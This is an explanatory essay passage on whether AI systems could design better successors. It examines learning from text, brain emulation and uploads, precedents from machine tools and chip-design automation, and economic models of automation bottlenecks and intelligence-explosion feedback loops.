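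Lenat's team, however, had to notice a piece of common sense before they could write it down, whereas ordinary text contains evidence of common sense that its writers didn't have to notice. For example, a sentence saying that a horse went into a barn with its head still wet is evidence that horses have heads. Learning from text therefore avoids the problem that people can't state most of what they know, although it still depends on text that people wrote.

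Sutton now calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he argues that the models gained a great deal from scale but that the finite supply of text will eventually hold them back. He thinks trying to make up the shortage with artificial data is a big mistake. Javed asks who would generate that data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on holiday. Both want systems that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton had already made a similar case in an essay with David Silver, which The Decoder describes in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

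Current training has moved part of the way towards this. When a program can check a proof or test a piece of code, reinforcement learning can strengthen solutions that no person wrote. People still choose most of the problems and build the checkers, so Javed's question is still a good one. Its answer changes if an AI system can do the engineers' job while they are away.

### A third route

As far as anyone has been able to test, Step 1 is right that people cannot write a human-like mind by hand. This does not mean they need an upload or a device that designs its own successor, because they can also build machines that learn. Learning required neither a theory of the mind nor a copy of a human brain, which nobody has yet made, and the first machines to learn this way could not design anything.

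A network in training designs itself only in the sense that nobody else chooses its weights. Engineers still set its architecture, its objective and the procedure for adjusting the weights, and training leaves these unchanged. A machine that designed its successor would have to choose them as well. Turing drew a similar distinction when he asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, and suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while ordinary laws change.

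It is also fair to doubt that a trained language model has a human-like mind. But the later steps of the argument require only a machine that is good at designing machines, even if it doesn't think as people do.

### Methods that can go further

Human-level AI is not enough to start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers argues that anyone who makes AI with an extendible method, one that people can easily improve, can soon make AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. He therefore has to defend the premise that the method will be extendible, because some ways of making a mind are not.

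Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but Chalmers points out that getting better at sex does not produce cleverer babies, though genetic engineering might. Copying a brain has a similar limit, because once the copy behaves just as the original does, making it more exact does not make it more intelligent. If copying brains were the only way to make AI, people might reach the human level and get no further.

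Chalmers counts three other methods as extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program. If a machine learned to be intelligent, people can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. If artificial evolution produced the machine, by repeatedly varying programs and keeping the better ones, people can improve that process too. Even a method that is not extendible might lead to one that is, for example if copies of brains helped researchers understand how thinking works.

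Cyc is a reason for some caution about the first of these. It is not a counterexample, because it never reached the human level. But its builders could always add another statement, and after forty years of doing so they still had nothing like a general intelligence. A program may be easy to extend without becoming much more intelligent. Chalmers himself doubted that direct programming would succeed, and in a talk that The New Atlantis reported, he called simulated evolution the most plausible way. So far, learning has done much better than either direct programming or simulated evolution.

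An opponent can still say that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, or that greater intelligence is possible but hard to reach from the human level. Humans might also be able to create intelligence equal to their own but no greater. Chalmers finds these ideas possible but not very plausible. Chess and Go programs are evidence against the last one, though only for skills that are easy to score.

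### Does it help to understand the result?

Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. This was part of the appeal, because a teacher could make a mind before anyone had a science of how minds work. Cyc's builders, by contrast, could trace every conclusion it reached, but this did not make it more capable.

Yet Turing also expected the experimenter to beat evolution by finding the causes of weaknesses, which takes some understanding. The ICLR Blogposts essay complains that developers of language models lack this understanding. They do not know which patterns a model has learned and which it has missed, so they can only fix faults one at a time as they appear. Developers can start sooner if they don't need to understand the result, but they then rely more on trial and error for each improvement.

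The same trade-off applies to an AI system that tries to improve on itself. The 2012 essay *Intelligence Explosion* observes that people don't understand their own ways of thinking and that most of their programs don't either, but predicts that one day the programs will. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that sustained self-improvement may be impossible until then. They draw on John von Neumann's conclusion that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself as well as its working parts. By analogy, they propose that a self-improving system must be able to obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving. They find that current models can do this only partially.

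They also point out that self-improvement tends to level off. When a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the answers often get worse. But a shortage of new information would explain this just as well as a shortage of self-knowledge.

How much self-knowledge a system needs also depends on what it is trying to change. Zhang and colleagues say that a language model needs a self-description that includes its parameters if it is to modify itself completely. A model that designs a successor to be trained from scratch has an easier task, because it can work on the code, the objective and the data. V4 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, easily enough for the 827 lines that define it. It could propose a change to those lines and test the result without understanding any of its own weights.

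## Could an uploaded mind start the process?

An upload would avoid the difficulty of writing a mind by copying one that already exists. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, suggests that engineers could do this without understanding the brain as a whole. They would need a detailed record of its parts and connections, plus the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, and a computer could work out the rest. Similarly, a program that imitates an old games console can run its games even if the programmer doesn't know how those games work.

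*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it. A simulation produces the same behaviour as the original by any means, while an emulation produces it through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

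### How to copy a brain

Researchers begin by recording a living brain's activity. Electrodes can detect individual spikes, the electrical pulses most neurons use to signal, but only in a few thousand cells at once. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This method covers up to about a million cells, but it is too slow to detect many spikes.

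The next step destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

Finally, modellers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, link the neurons as the map shows, and adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. They can then attach the model to a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

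Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In late 2025, the field stood roughly as follows:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 300 | Complete, for about ten worms | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Images complete, corrections under way | Up to about 80% |
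| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Large regions, but not every cell separately |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly corrected | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | About 100 with one probe |

### Why a wiring map is not a mind

Biologists have had a map of the worm's nervous system since 1986, yet no model reproduces everything the worm does. One of the best models, from 2024, covers 136 of the worm's neurons and imitates its zigzag crawl toward food.

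A map shows how many connections there are between two neurons. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it leaves out how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the neurons' electrical properties. It also leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what you would expect from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't directly connected to.

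A map also records a brain's connections at only one moment, but those connections change as the brain learns. Most models keep them fixed. This matters for the argument about successors because an uploaded engineer whose connections never changed could not remember the result of yesterday's experiment.

### What a map costs

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost roughly $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have many more branches. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that correcting a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes and correcting a mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, correcting the mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 1.4 million person-years.

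This is why the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, put such a high price on a complete mouse map in 2023. It estimated that the map would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for the images, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Schons, who led the 2025 report, now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out the connections. The non-profit E11 Bio has found a way to give each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, which makes neighbours easier to tell apart. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts human correction by a factor of about 80.

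Even divided by 80, the Wellcome Trust's correction costs are still about $90–260 million, excluding the images, so reaching the $100 million estimate would also require savings on the images. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions, which is easier to believe. The first human map would cost about a thousand times as much, or roughly a hundred billion dollars.

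### The fly in the computer

The best evidence that a map of a brain's connections provides much of what is needed to simulate it comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 neurons in the fly's brain and their 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team gave every neuron the same properties and made the strength of each link between neurons proportional to the number of connections on the map. They fitted only one number, the strength of a single connection, so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its top rate.

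The team then tested the model's predictions in living flies. They recorded neurons predicted to respond to a taste, silenced neurons predicted to be necessary for feeding, and used light to switch on neurons predicted to set off a behaviour. Of 164 such predictions, 91 per cent were right. That is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the predictions were mainly about feeding and cleaning the antennae. The simulated neurons were silent until stimulated and could not learn.

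In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu works, attached this model to a virtual body. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". In the video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and eats.

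The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The wiring between the simulated neurons came from the map. Engineers added nearly everything that joined those neurons to the world:

- They chose which sensory neurons a taste or a speck of dust would activate, and how strongly.
- They read the brain's output from a handful of neurons, such as two for steering and one for forward speed, although more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a real fly's brain to its body.
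- They decided by hand how much the firing of each of these neurons would change the fly's movement.
- They left the leg movements to separate controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies.

The model also had a visual system, but it had little effect on what the fly did. Eon adds that nobody should take the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

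Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fly a worm's nervous system. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, but the trained network had done all the learning, and the team points out that random wiring would have worked just as well as the worm's. Shiu's 164 predictions are much better evidence than any video, because each concerned particular neurons and could have turned out wrong.

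In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a better map, which shows the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord and is the largest brain map so far. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the brain most of the way to the muscles. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the map contains 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years of human correction. Two days after the map was published, a graduate student with help from GPT-6 Astra had a simulated fly based on the wiring map running in the game Minecraft, and the article concluded that brain emulation was coming within reach of hobbyists.

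Mineault examined this and similar demonstrations, including a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator had said that it was overtrained on one song and did not work on others. In other projects, a flexible trained program produced most of the behavior, much as in the worm-fly hybrid.

### Eighty-six billion guesses

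Computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. A team at Fudan University in China ran one on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train most AI. The model, described in their paper *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections. It ran 65 times slower than a real brain when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower at 30 times a second. Schons writes that a run published in 2024 simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would have taken about ten hours at the slower speed. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

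The team guessed the wiring by extrapolating from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections a real one has. The run shows that the number of neurons is no longer the main obstacle, but nobody has the data to say how those neurons should connect and behave.

### What an upload gains and what it lacks

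Suppose that people overcome all this and upload a good AI engineer. At first the upload is no better at engineering than the person was. It does have some advantages that no person has:

- **Speed.** On faster hardware it does more thinking in a day, though whether that makes it more intelligent is a separate question.
- **Copies.** An engineer takes decades to train, but a copy of a trained engineer takes only as long as copying the file.
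- **Pausing.** The upload can stop while it waits for a result and use almost no computing power. Its owner can also save it when it is fresh and start every new job from that point.
- **Safe experiments on itself.** It can save a backup, change something in a copy, see what happens and discard the copy if the change does harm.

An uploaded engineer would lack a theory of how its own mind works. Emulation was attractive because nobody needed such a theory, so the upload would know no more than the original engineer did about why its billions of connections produce good engineering.

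The first uploads might not be engineers. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human brain without any individual's memories or skills. Such an upload would need 25 years of growing up and training, which would take two and a half years at ten times human speed. This education would work only if the modellers had got the rules of learning right, which is among the hardest parts of the problem.

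### A thousand copies at ten times the speed

Take 1,000 copies of an uploaded AI engineer, each running ten times as fast as a person. Suppose first that they have unlimited laboratories and that every result arrives as soon as they want it. In one year they do

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 engineer-years of work.

The copies could finish a 10,000-year project in a year only if they could divide the work perfectly. If each step depends on the one before, extra copies cannot help, and the work goes only ten times as fast. Other projects would go somewhere between 10 and 10,000 times as fast. The copies may also share the same blind spots, because they all started as the same person.

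Now suppose that experiments take a fixed amount of real time. A human engineer spends four weeks thinking and then four weeks on an experiment, and so gets through six rounds in a working year of 48 weeks. An upload does the same thinking in 0.4 weeks but still has to wait four weeks for the result:

48 ÷ (0.4 + 4) ≈ 10.9 rounds a year.

An upload running at ten times human speed makes only 1.8 times as much progress as a human engineer. Even an infinitely fast upload could complete only 12 rounds. If each of the 1,000 copies has its own laboratory, together they do the work of about 1,800 human engineers instead of 10,000.

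With only ten laboratories, the result is far worse. Each can run 12 experiments a year, for a total of 120, the same number that 20 human engineers would run with a laboratory each. The copies could spend the rest of their time choosing which 120 experiments to run. This would help, since a well-chosen experiment can make many poor ones unnecessary, but it seems unlikely to make up the whole difference.

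AI research includes both kinds of work. Testing a short piece of code takes seconds, so fast thinkers would gain a lot there. Training a large model takes weeks on many chips, and the uploads would need chips too. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, so 1,000 copies would need 20 million even at human speed. To reach ten times human speed, a model like Fudan's would have to run 650 to 1,200 times faster than it did.

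The fixed waiting time does not apply to experiments on the uploads themselves. Researchers would need only three days to find out whether a change helps a copy learn over a month of its own experience.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that uploads would transform the world even if they became no smarter. Raising a human worker takes about twenty years, but uploaded workers could be copied as fast as factories built computers to run them. Employers would copy the few hundred people who were best at their jobs, and competition among the copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running one. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson guesses that such an economy might double every month or so, compared with about every fifteen years today.

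Hanson assumes that people would find only small improvements to the uploaded minds, so the growth comes from having more workers who think faster. This falls short of step 4, in which each machine designs a better one, though an economy growing that fast could pay for a lot of research into better machines.

The case depends on uploads being cheap. If a GPU costs two dollars an hour to rent, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, and a model with more realistic neurons would need more. An engineer who earns $200 an hour is 200 times cheaper. The price of computing has fallen by far more than this in the past, so the gap does not refute Hanson. But uploads would have to be cheaper than other kinds of AI as well as people, and other kinds of AI avoid the expense of imitating every neuron. Hanson expected uploads to arrive before other machines could do most human jobs, and much of the case depends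 on that order.

### Can an upload improve itself?

Chalmers doubted that copying brains was an extendible method. Engineers could try to change the copy, but brains are hard to improve because evolution did not build them from separate parts that can be upgraded one at a time. Many drugs that act on a single chemical in the brain affect mood, sleep and memory together, and changing an upload's neurons could easily have similar side effects. Engineers who added neurons would also have to work out what to connect them to.

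On the other hand, an upload would be a far better subject for neuroscience than any animal. Researchers could record every one of its neurons for as long as they liked, which nobody has managed even with a worm, and they could repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point.

They could also make progress by trial and error. Suppose that 1,000 copies each try a different small change, live with it for a year of their own time and then take a test. At ten times human speed, this allows ten rounds in a calendar year. If the best change in each round made the upload 1 per cent better at research, and the gains compounded, it would be about 10 per cent better after ten rounds (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105). Nobody knows whether 1 per cent is realistic, or how soon the easy changes would run out.

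A thousand uploaded engineers could start the chain of successors by working as a large, fast research team that designs ordinary neural networks, as human engineers do. They would not need to work on their own brains, and the next machine in the line would not be an upload.

### Would uploads arrive in time?

By 2026, much of the disagreement was about timing. Schons thinks that researchers could accurately emulate a fly or a zebrafish larva within three to eight years. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human estimate assumes that mapping will become much cheaper, since Schons puts the cost of a human map alone at a hundred billion dollars at present prices. Schons also allows for a human emulation taking 20 to 50 years longer. Eon is far more optimistic. The Decoder's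 *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, though nobody has yet mapped one.

Uploads arriving in the late 2040s would be soon enough to start the process if no other machine could design AI by then. But machines that learn already do part of an engineer's work, and if they take over AI design first, uploads will not start the process.

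More capable AI would also speed up brain emulation, because software can take over the work of correcting the maps. Schons doubts that this would shorten the whole project by much. Tissue takes time to preserve, swell and stain, whatever the software, and dozens of steps must be done in sequence. Researchers would also have to practise on animals first, because scanning destroys the brain and a team that had recorded the wrong things could not rescan it. Human uploads would probably still arrive some time after the AI that made them possible.

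Uploads could still matter if governments stopped other AI development for long enough. Some people have hoped for uploads because a copied person would at least have human values. Schons took up the subject with a similar hope, that researchers could pass human ways of thinking on to AI, but has become less sure because AI is advancing so fast.

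## What does the automation of manufacturing show?

If uploads arrive too late to start the process, the argument depends on other machines that can design their own successors, and industry looks like a precedent. People with hand tools made the first machine tools, the powered machines that cut metal to shape. Those helped people make more precise machine tools, and after two centuries of this, nobody can make a modern engine or computer chip by hand at any price. Transistors, the tiny electronic switches in a chip, are far too small to see, and a worker who could somehow place one every second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to place a billion. By analogy, people might one day be unable to design a competitive AI system themselves.

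### A screw that made better screws

The history of the screw shows how a tool can help make a better version of itself. Before about 1800, according to Linda Hall Library's *Henry Maudslay*, every hand-cut thread was slightly different, so a nut that fitted one screw would probably fit no other. A screw-cutting lathe avoids this by copying the thread of a long "lead screw". As the lathe turns a metal rod, the lead screw also turns and moves a cutting tool along the rod, cutting a spiral. Gears between the rod and the lead screw set the spacing of the new thread. If the lead screw has 30 threads to the inch and turns half as fast as the rod, the new screw has 60.

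Such a lathe needs a good screw before it can cut one. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916) describes how Maudslay, a London engineer, made his. He mounted cylinders of wood, tin or brass so that they could turn, and set a hardened, crescent-shaped knife against them at a precise angle. The slanted blade drove each cylinder forward as it turned, while a small tool cut the thread. Maudslay made hundreds of screws this way and built the best of them into a lathe in about 1797. With improved lathes from about 1800, he cut the best screws anyone had yet made. One was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch. People used it mainly to mark the scales of astronomical and other instruments, with divisions too fine to see without a microscope.

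Other people had parts of the idea too. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* (Battison, 1966) describes a drawing of a screw-cutting lathe from 1483 and a lathe much like Maudslay's that David Wilkinson developed in Rhode Island in 1798. Battison also notes that Maudslay's lathe could pass on only the accuracy its maker had built into it. A copied screw has the errors of the original, plus new ones from the gears and the frame. Copying therefore could not have produced the improvement, some of which came from Maudslay choosing the best of several hundred screws.

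Accurate machines also need flat surfaces, and Maudslay's workshop made flat plates three at a time. The workers rubbed the plates against one another and scraped off the points that stuck out. They needed three because a slightly domed plate can fit a slightly hollow one perfectly. But if plates A and C both fit a hollow plate B, then A and C are both domed and will not fit each other. All three pairs fit only when all three plates are flat. With this method, people using hand scrapers could make plates flatter than any they already had. The extra accuracy came from people comparing the plates.

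Hand methods also lasted longer than the analogy suggests. A foot-powered wooden lathe from 1800 was still in use in 1879, and some English chair makers were reportedly using similar ones in 1916. The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* gives the Maudslay lathe's accuracy as several thousandths of an inch, but a chair leg does not need that much accuracy. Human-designed AI could also survive wherever it is good enough for the job.

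### Von Neumann's threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can make something more complicated than itself. He noticed that two opposite answers both seem obvious. Living things have descended from far simpler ancestors, so some things can clearly produce descendants more complicated than themselves. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as rules for building it, which suggests that each generation has to be simpler than the last.

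Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become explosive. He guessed that a machine at the threshold would have millions of simple parts, but he had no good estimate and no satisfactory definition of complexity. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he was more interested in how complexity grows than in copying, which even crystals can do.

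His solution was to keep the description apart from the machinery that uses it. One part of the machine builds whatever a tape describes, another copies the tape, and a third controls the other two and puts the copied tape into the new machine. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine makes a copy of itself. If the tape also describes an extra part, the offspring has that part even though the parent does not.

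This answers the objection that machines can only make simpler machines. It doesn't show that their successors will be better, because the new machine is only as good as the description on the tape. In living things, random changes alter the description and natural selection keeps the useful ones, whereas in a factory engineers write it. About a dozen different machine tools can together make nearly all of their own parts, but people have to direct the cutting and assemble the parts.

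### Making and designing

Factories automated production long before anyone automated design. Between 1800 and 1808, Maudslay built machines for the Portsmouth dockyard that made pulley blocks for the navy's ships. The machines took over work that craftsmen had done by hand, but Marc Brunel did most of the design and Maudslay worked out the details. For the next century and a half, industry continued to use machines for production and people for design.

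The factory analogy is therefore strongest in showing that machines can build other machines from an existing design. The argument about AI depends little on this, because making another AI system of the same design is already as easy as copying a file. A factory full of machines that follow other people's designs is not an example of step 4, in which each machine designs a better one.

Computer chips are much closer to one, because computers have helped to design computers for decades. IBM engineers began using them to document new designs in the late 1950s, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*. By 1966, James Koford and colleagues at IBM could enter a circuit on a screen, have a program check it for errors, and convert it automatically into the patterns a factory uses to make it. IBM's chips had four circuits each in the late 1960s. *EDA in IBM*, by Darringer, Davidson and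 colleagues, describes how the company's design software developed alongside its hardware until a single module held a billion transistors, too many for anyone to lay out on paper.

Today's tools automate more of chip design. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) reports that an AI agent from the design-software company Empyrean cut one layout task from four weeks to one. Agents from Empyrean's larger rivals can write a circuit's code from a specification, test it and correct the faults. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Architect Labs announced a chip in August 2026 that AI had developed almost entirely. But across the industry, human engineers still decide what a chip should do and how it should work. Synopsys, one of the largest makers of design software, is preparing agents for most stages of design, up to producing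 the patterns used in manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* notes that people will still approve the results. The company has said that "human engineers will and must always be in the loop". This describes how Synopsys wants its customers to work, but it is not evidence that machines could never do the engineers' remaining work.

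### Why chips did not set off an explosion

The writer Magnus Vinding thinks this history should make people doubt the whole argument. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that people have always used their latest tools to make the next ones, and that these tools already have abilities no human has. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's faster chips gave its designers more powerful computers, which could run better simulations and take over more of the design of the next chips. Intel was in this sense a superhuman intelligence that improved itself. Yet its growth slowed as it got larger, as happened at most big technology companies.

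The research behind the chips supports the same conclusion. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Those researchers had far better computers than their predecessors, but the computers did not help enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

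But Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, a factor of 2²⁵, or more than 30 million. After that much progress, it is not very surprising that the next doubling should need 18 times as many people as the first.

This also suggests a reply to Vinding, which is that people stayed in every one of these loops. Chips became 30 million times denser, but they could not do most of the researchers' work, so the number of researchers grew only as fast as companies could hire them. If chips had been able to do all of it, and a chip with twice as many transistors did twice as much research, the supply of research would have grown 30-million-fold while the need for it grew 18-fold. That estimate of supply is far too high, because doubling a computer's power rarely doubles what it discovers,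 and engineers have to test new manufacturing methods in real factories. But the supply could have grown far less and still exceeded the need. The history of chips is therefore good evidence about machines that help human designers, but much weaker evidence about machines that replace them.

### What the last few per cent are worth

Some arithmetic shows why it matters so much whether people stay in the loop. Suppose that designing a successor takes 100 weeks of work, one task after another, and that machines make 90 of those weeks instant. The other ten weeks take as long as before, so the whole job goes ten times as fast. If machines make 99 weeks instant, one week is left and the job goes a hundred times as fast. When machines do a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, the overall speed-up is

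1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the work that machines don't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If machines do 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast, the whole job speeds up 5.3-fold. If they do it a thousand times as fast, the job speeds up 9.9-fold, and even faster machines can't bring it past tenfold. Automating another 9 per cent of the work raises that limit to a hundredfold. An agent that cuts layout from four weeks to one makes a year-long chip project only about 6 per cent faster (52 weeks ÷ 49 weeks ≈ 1.06).

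Even the tenfold figure can be too optimistic. If a company has 100 engineers working in parallel and machines take over the work of 90 of them, progress becomes ten times as fast only if those 90 can move to the remaining work and divide it up efficiently. If they can't, and progress still depends on how fast the other ten work, it doesn't speed up. The tenfold figure could also be too low if cheap machine work can replace some of what people still do.

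A long history of modest gains could still be followed by a sudden change. Each time machines took over another part of chip design, the people who did the rest limited the speed. But when automation goes from 98 to 99 per cent of the work, the maximum speed-up doubles from 50 times to 100 times. At 100 per cent, people no longer limit the speed, though other things soon will.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, builds a similar idea into a model of research. Producing new ideas takes many tasks, and doing one extremely well cannot make up for neglecting another, so the scarcest task limits overall progress. If machines take over a fixed share of the tasks, progress gets a one-time boost, after which the number of human researchers limits it again.

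The result changes if automation keeps going. Suppose 1,000 researchers divide their time equally among 100 tasks, or ten per task. Once machines do 90 of the tasks, each remaining task has 100 researchers. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, this growing concentration of researchers can support steady growth without adding more of them. In this version of the model, growth can explode only when machines do every task. Partial automation could be enough if more of one task could easily make up for less of another, but the economists consider that the less natural assumption.

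They also doubt that full automation would guarantee an explosion. Good ideas may get harder to find, even for machines that might be better than people at finding them. Physical laws can also limit how much a task can be improved. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much useful work they can get from heat.

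Better machines raise productivity little unless they also take over new tasks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they already used, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

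Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes in about 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor replies in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that automation will come sooner. He predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

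These forecasts cover whole economies, including farming, nursing and building houses. AI research involves fewer kinds of task, and people do most of them at a computer. The last tasks holding back AI research could be automated decades before those holding back the economy, so slow economic growth would not rule out AI systems rapidly designing better ones.

### Three loops and their factories

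Vinding has a further reply, which is that removing the human programmers would only expose other bottlenecks. With a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon depend on the supply of hardware and energy. Speeding that up means speeding up much of the economy. Whether this is right depends on which part of AI development the machines take over. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research group Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops:

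| Loop | What machines would do | Delay in each round | Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and other programs | About three months to train a new model | No new ones |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and better ways to make them | Many months | Existing ones, with new equipment or methods |
| Chip production | Mine materials, then build and run chip factories | Years | New ones, with robots to build and run them |

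Davidson and colleagues expect machines to take over software first, since AI companies can observe their own programmers and the work is entirely on computers. Chip technology would come later because its experiments are physical and specialists pass on much of their knowledge without writing it down. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but they estimate that the industry would need about a year to make as many new chips as it has already sold. Chip production would probably come last because it needs advanced robots.

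These loops might keep speeding up once machines did all the work. Davidson and colleagues put the chance at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three, as long as regulation or war does not interfere. For chips, they draw on the same kind of history as Bloom and colleagues. Each doubling of hardware research, they find, has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The figures for Moore's law roughly agree, because an 18-fold rise in researchers is 4.2 doublings, and 25 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 6. Bloom and colleagues conclude from such numbers that ideas are getting harder to find, while Davidson and colleagues conclude that a loop without people would probably accelerate. Both conclusions can be right, but the ratio is likely to fall as chips approach physical limits. Past research also used more laboratories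 and equipment, which thinking machines alone would not supply.

The high figure for all three loops rests on simpler reasoning. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling their number doubles how many they can build, and any improvement in their design makes growth faster. Scarce raw materials could limit this growth, though innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. Of the three loops, this one most resembles the history of machine tools, and it is also the slowest to start.

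The software loop resembles manufacturing least because it needs no new factories, but it has to run on existing chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could eventually be equivalent to a ten-trillion-fold increase in computing power, though this is a guess about methods nobody has invented. If the gains run out much earlier, further progress will have to wait for better chips, and then for more factories.

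## What does the gap between monkeys and humans show?

Even a modest improvement in AI software might make human-designed AI obsolete, if the analogy with monkeys and apes holds. Monkeys and apes have hands, social lives and brains with much the same parts as ours, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If an AI system designed only a little better than a human mind were as far beyond us as we are beyond them, human-designed AI would have almost no chance of competing with it.

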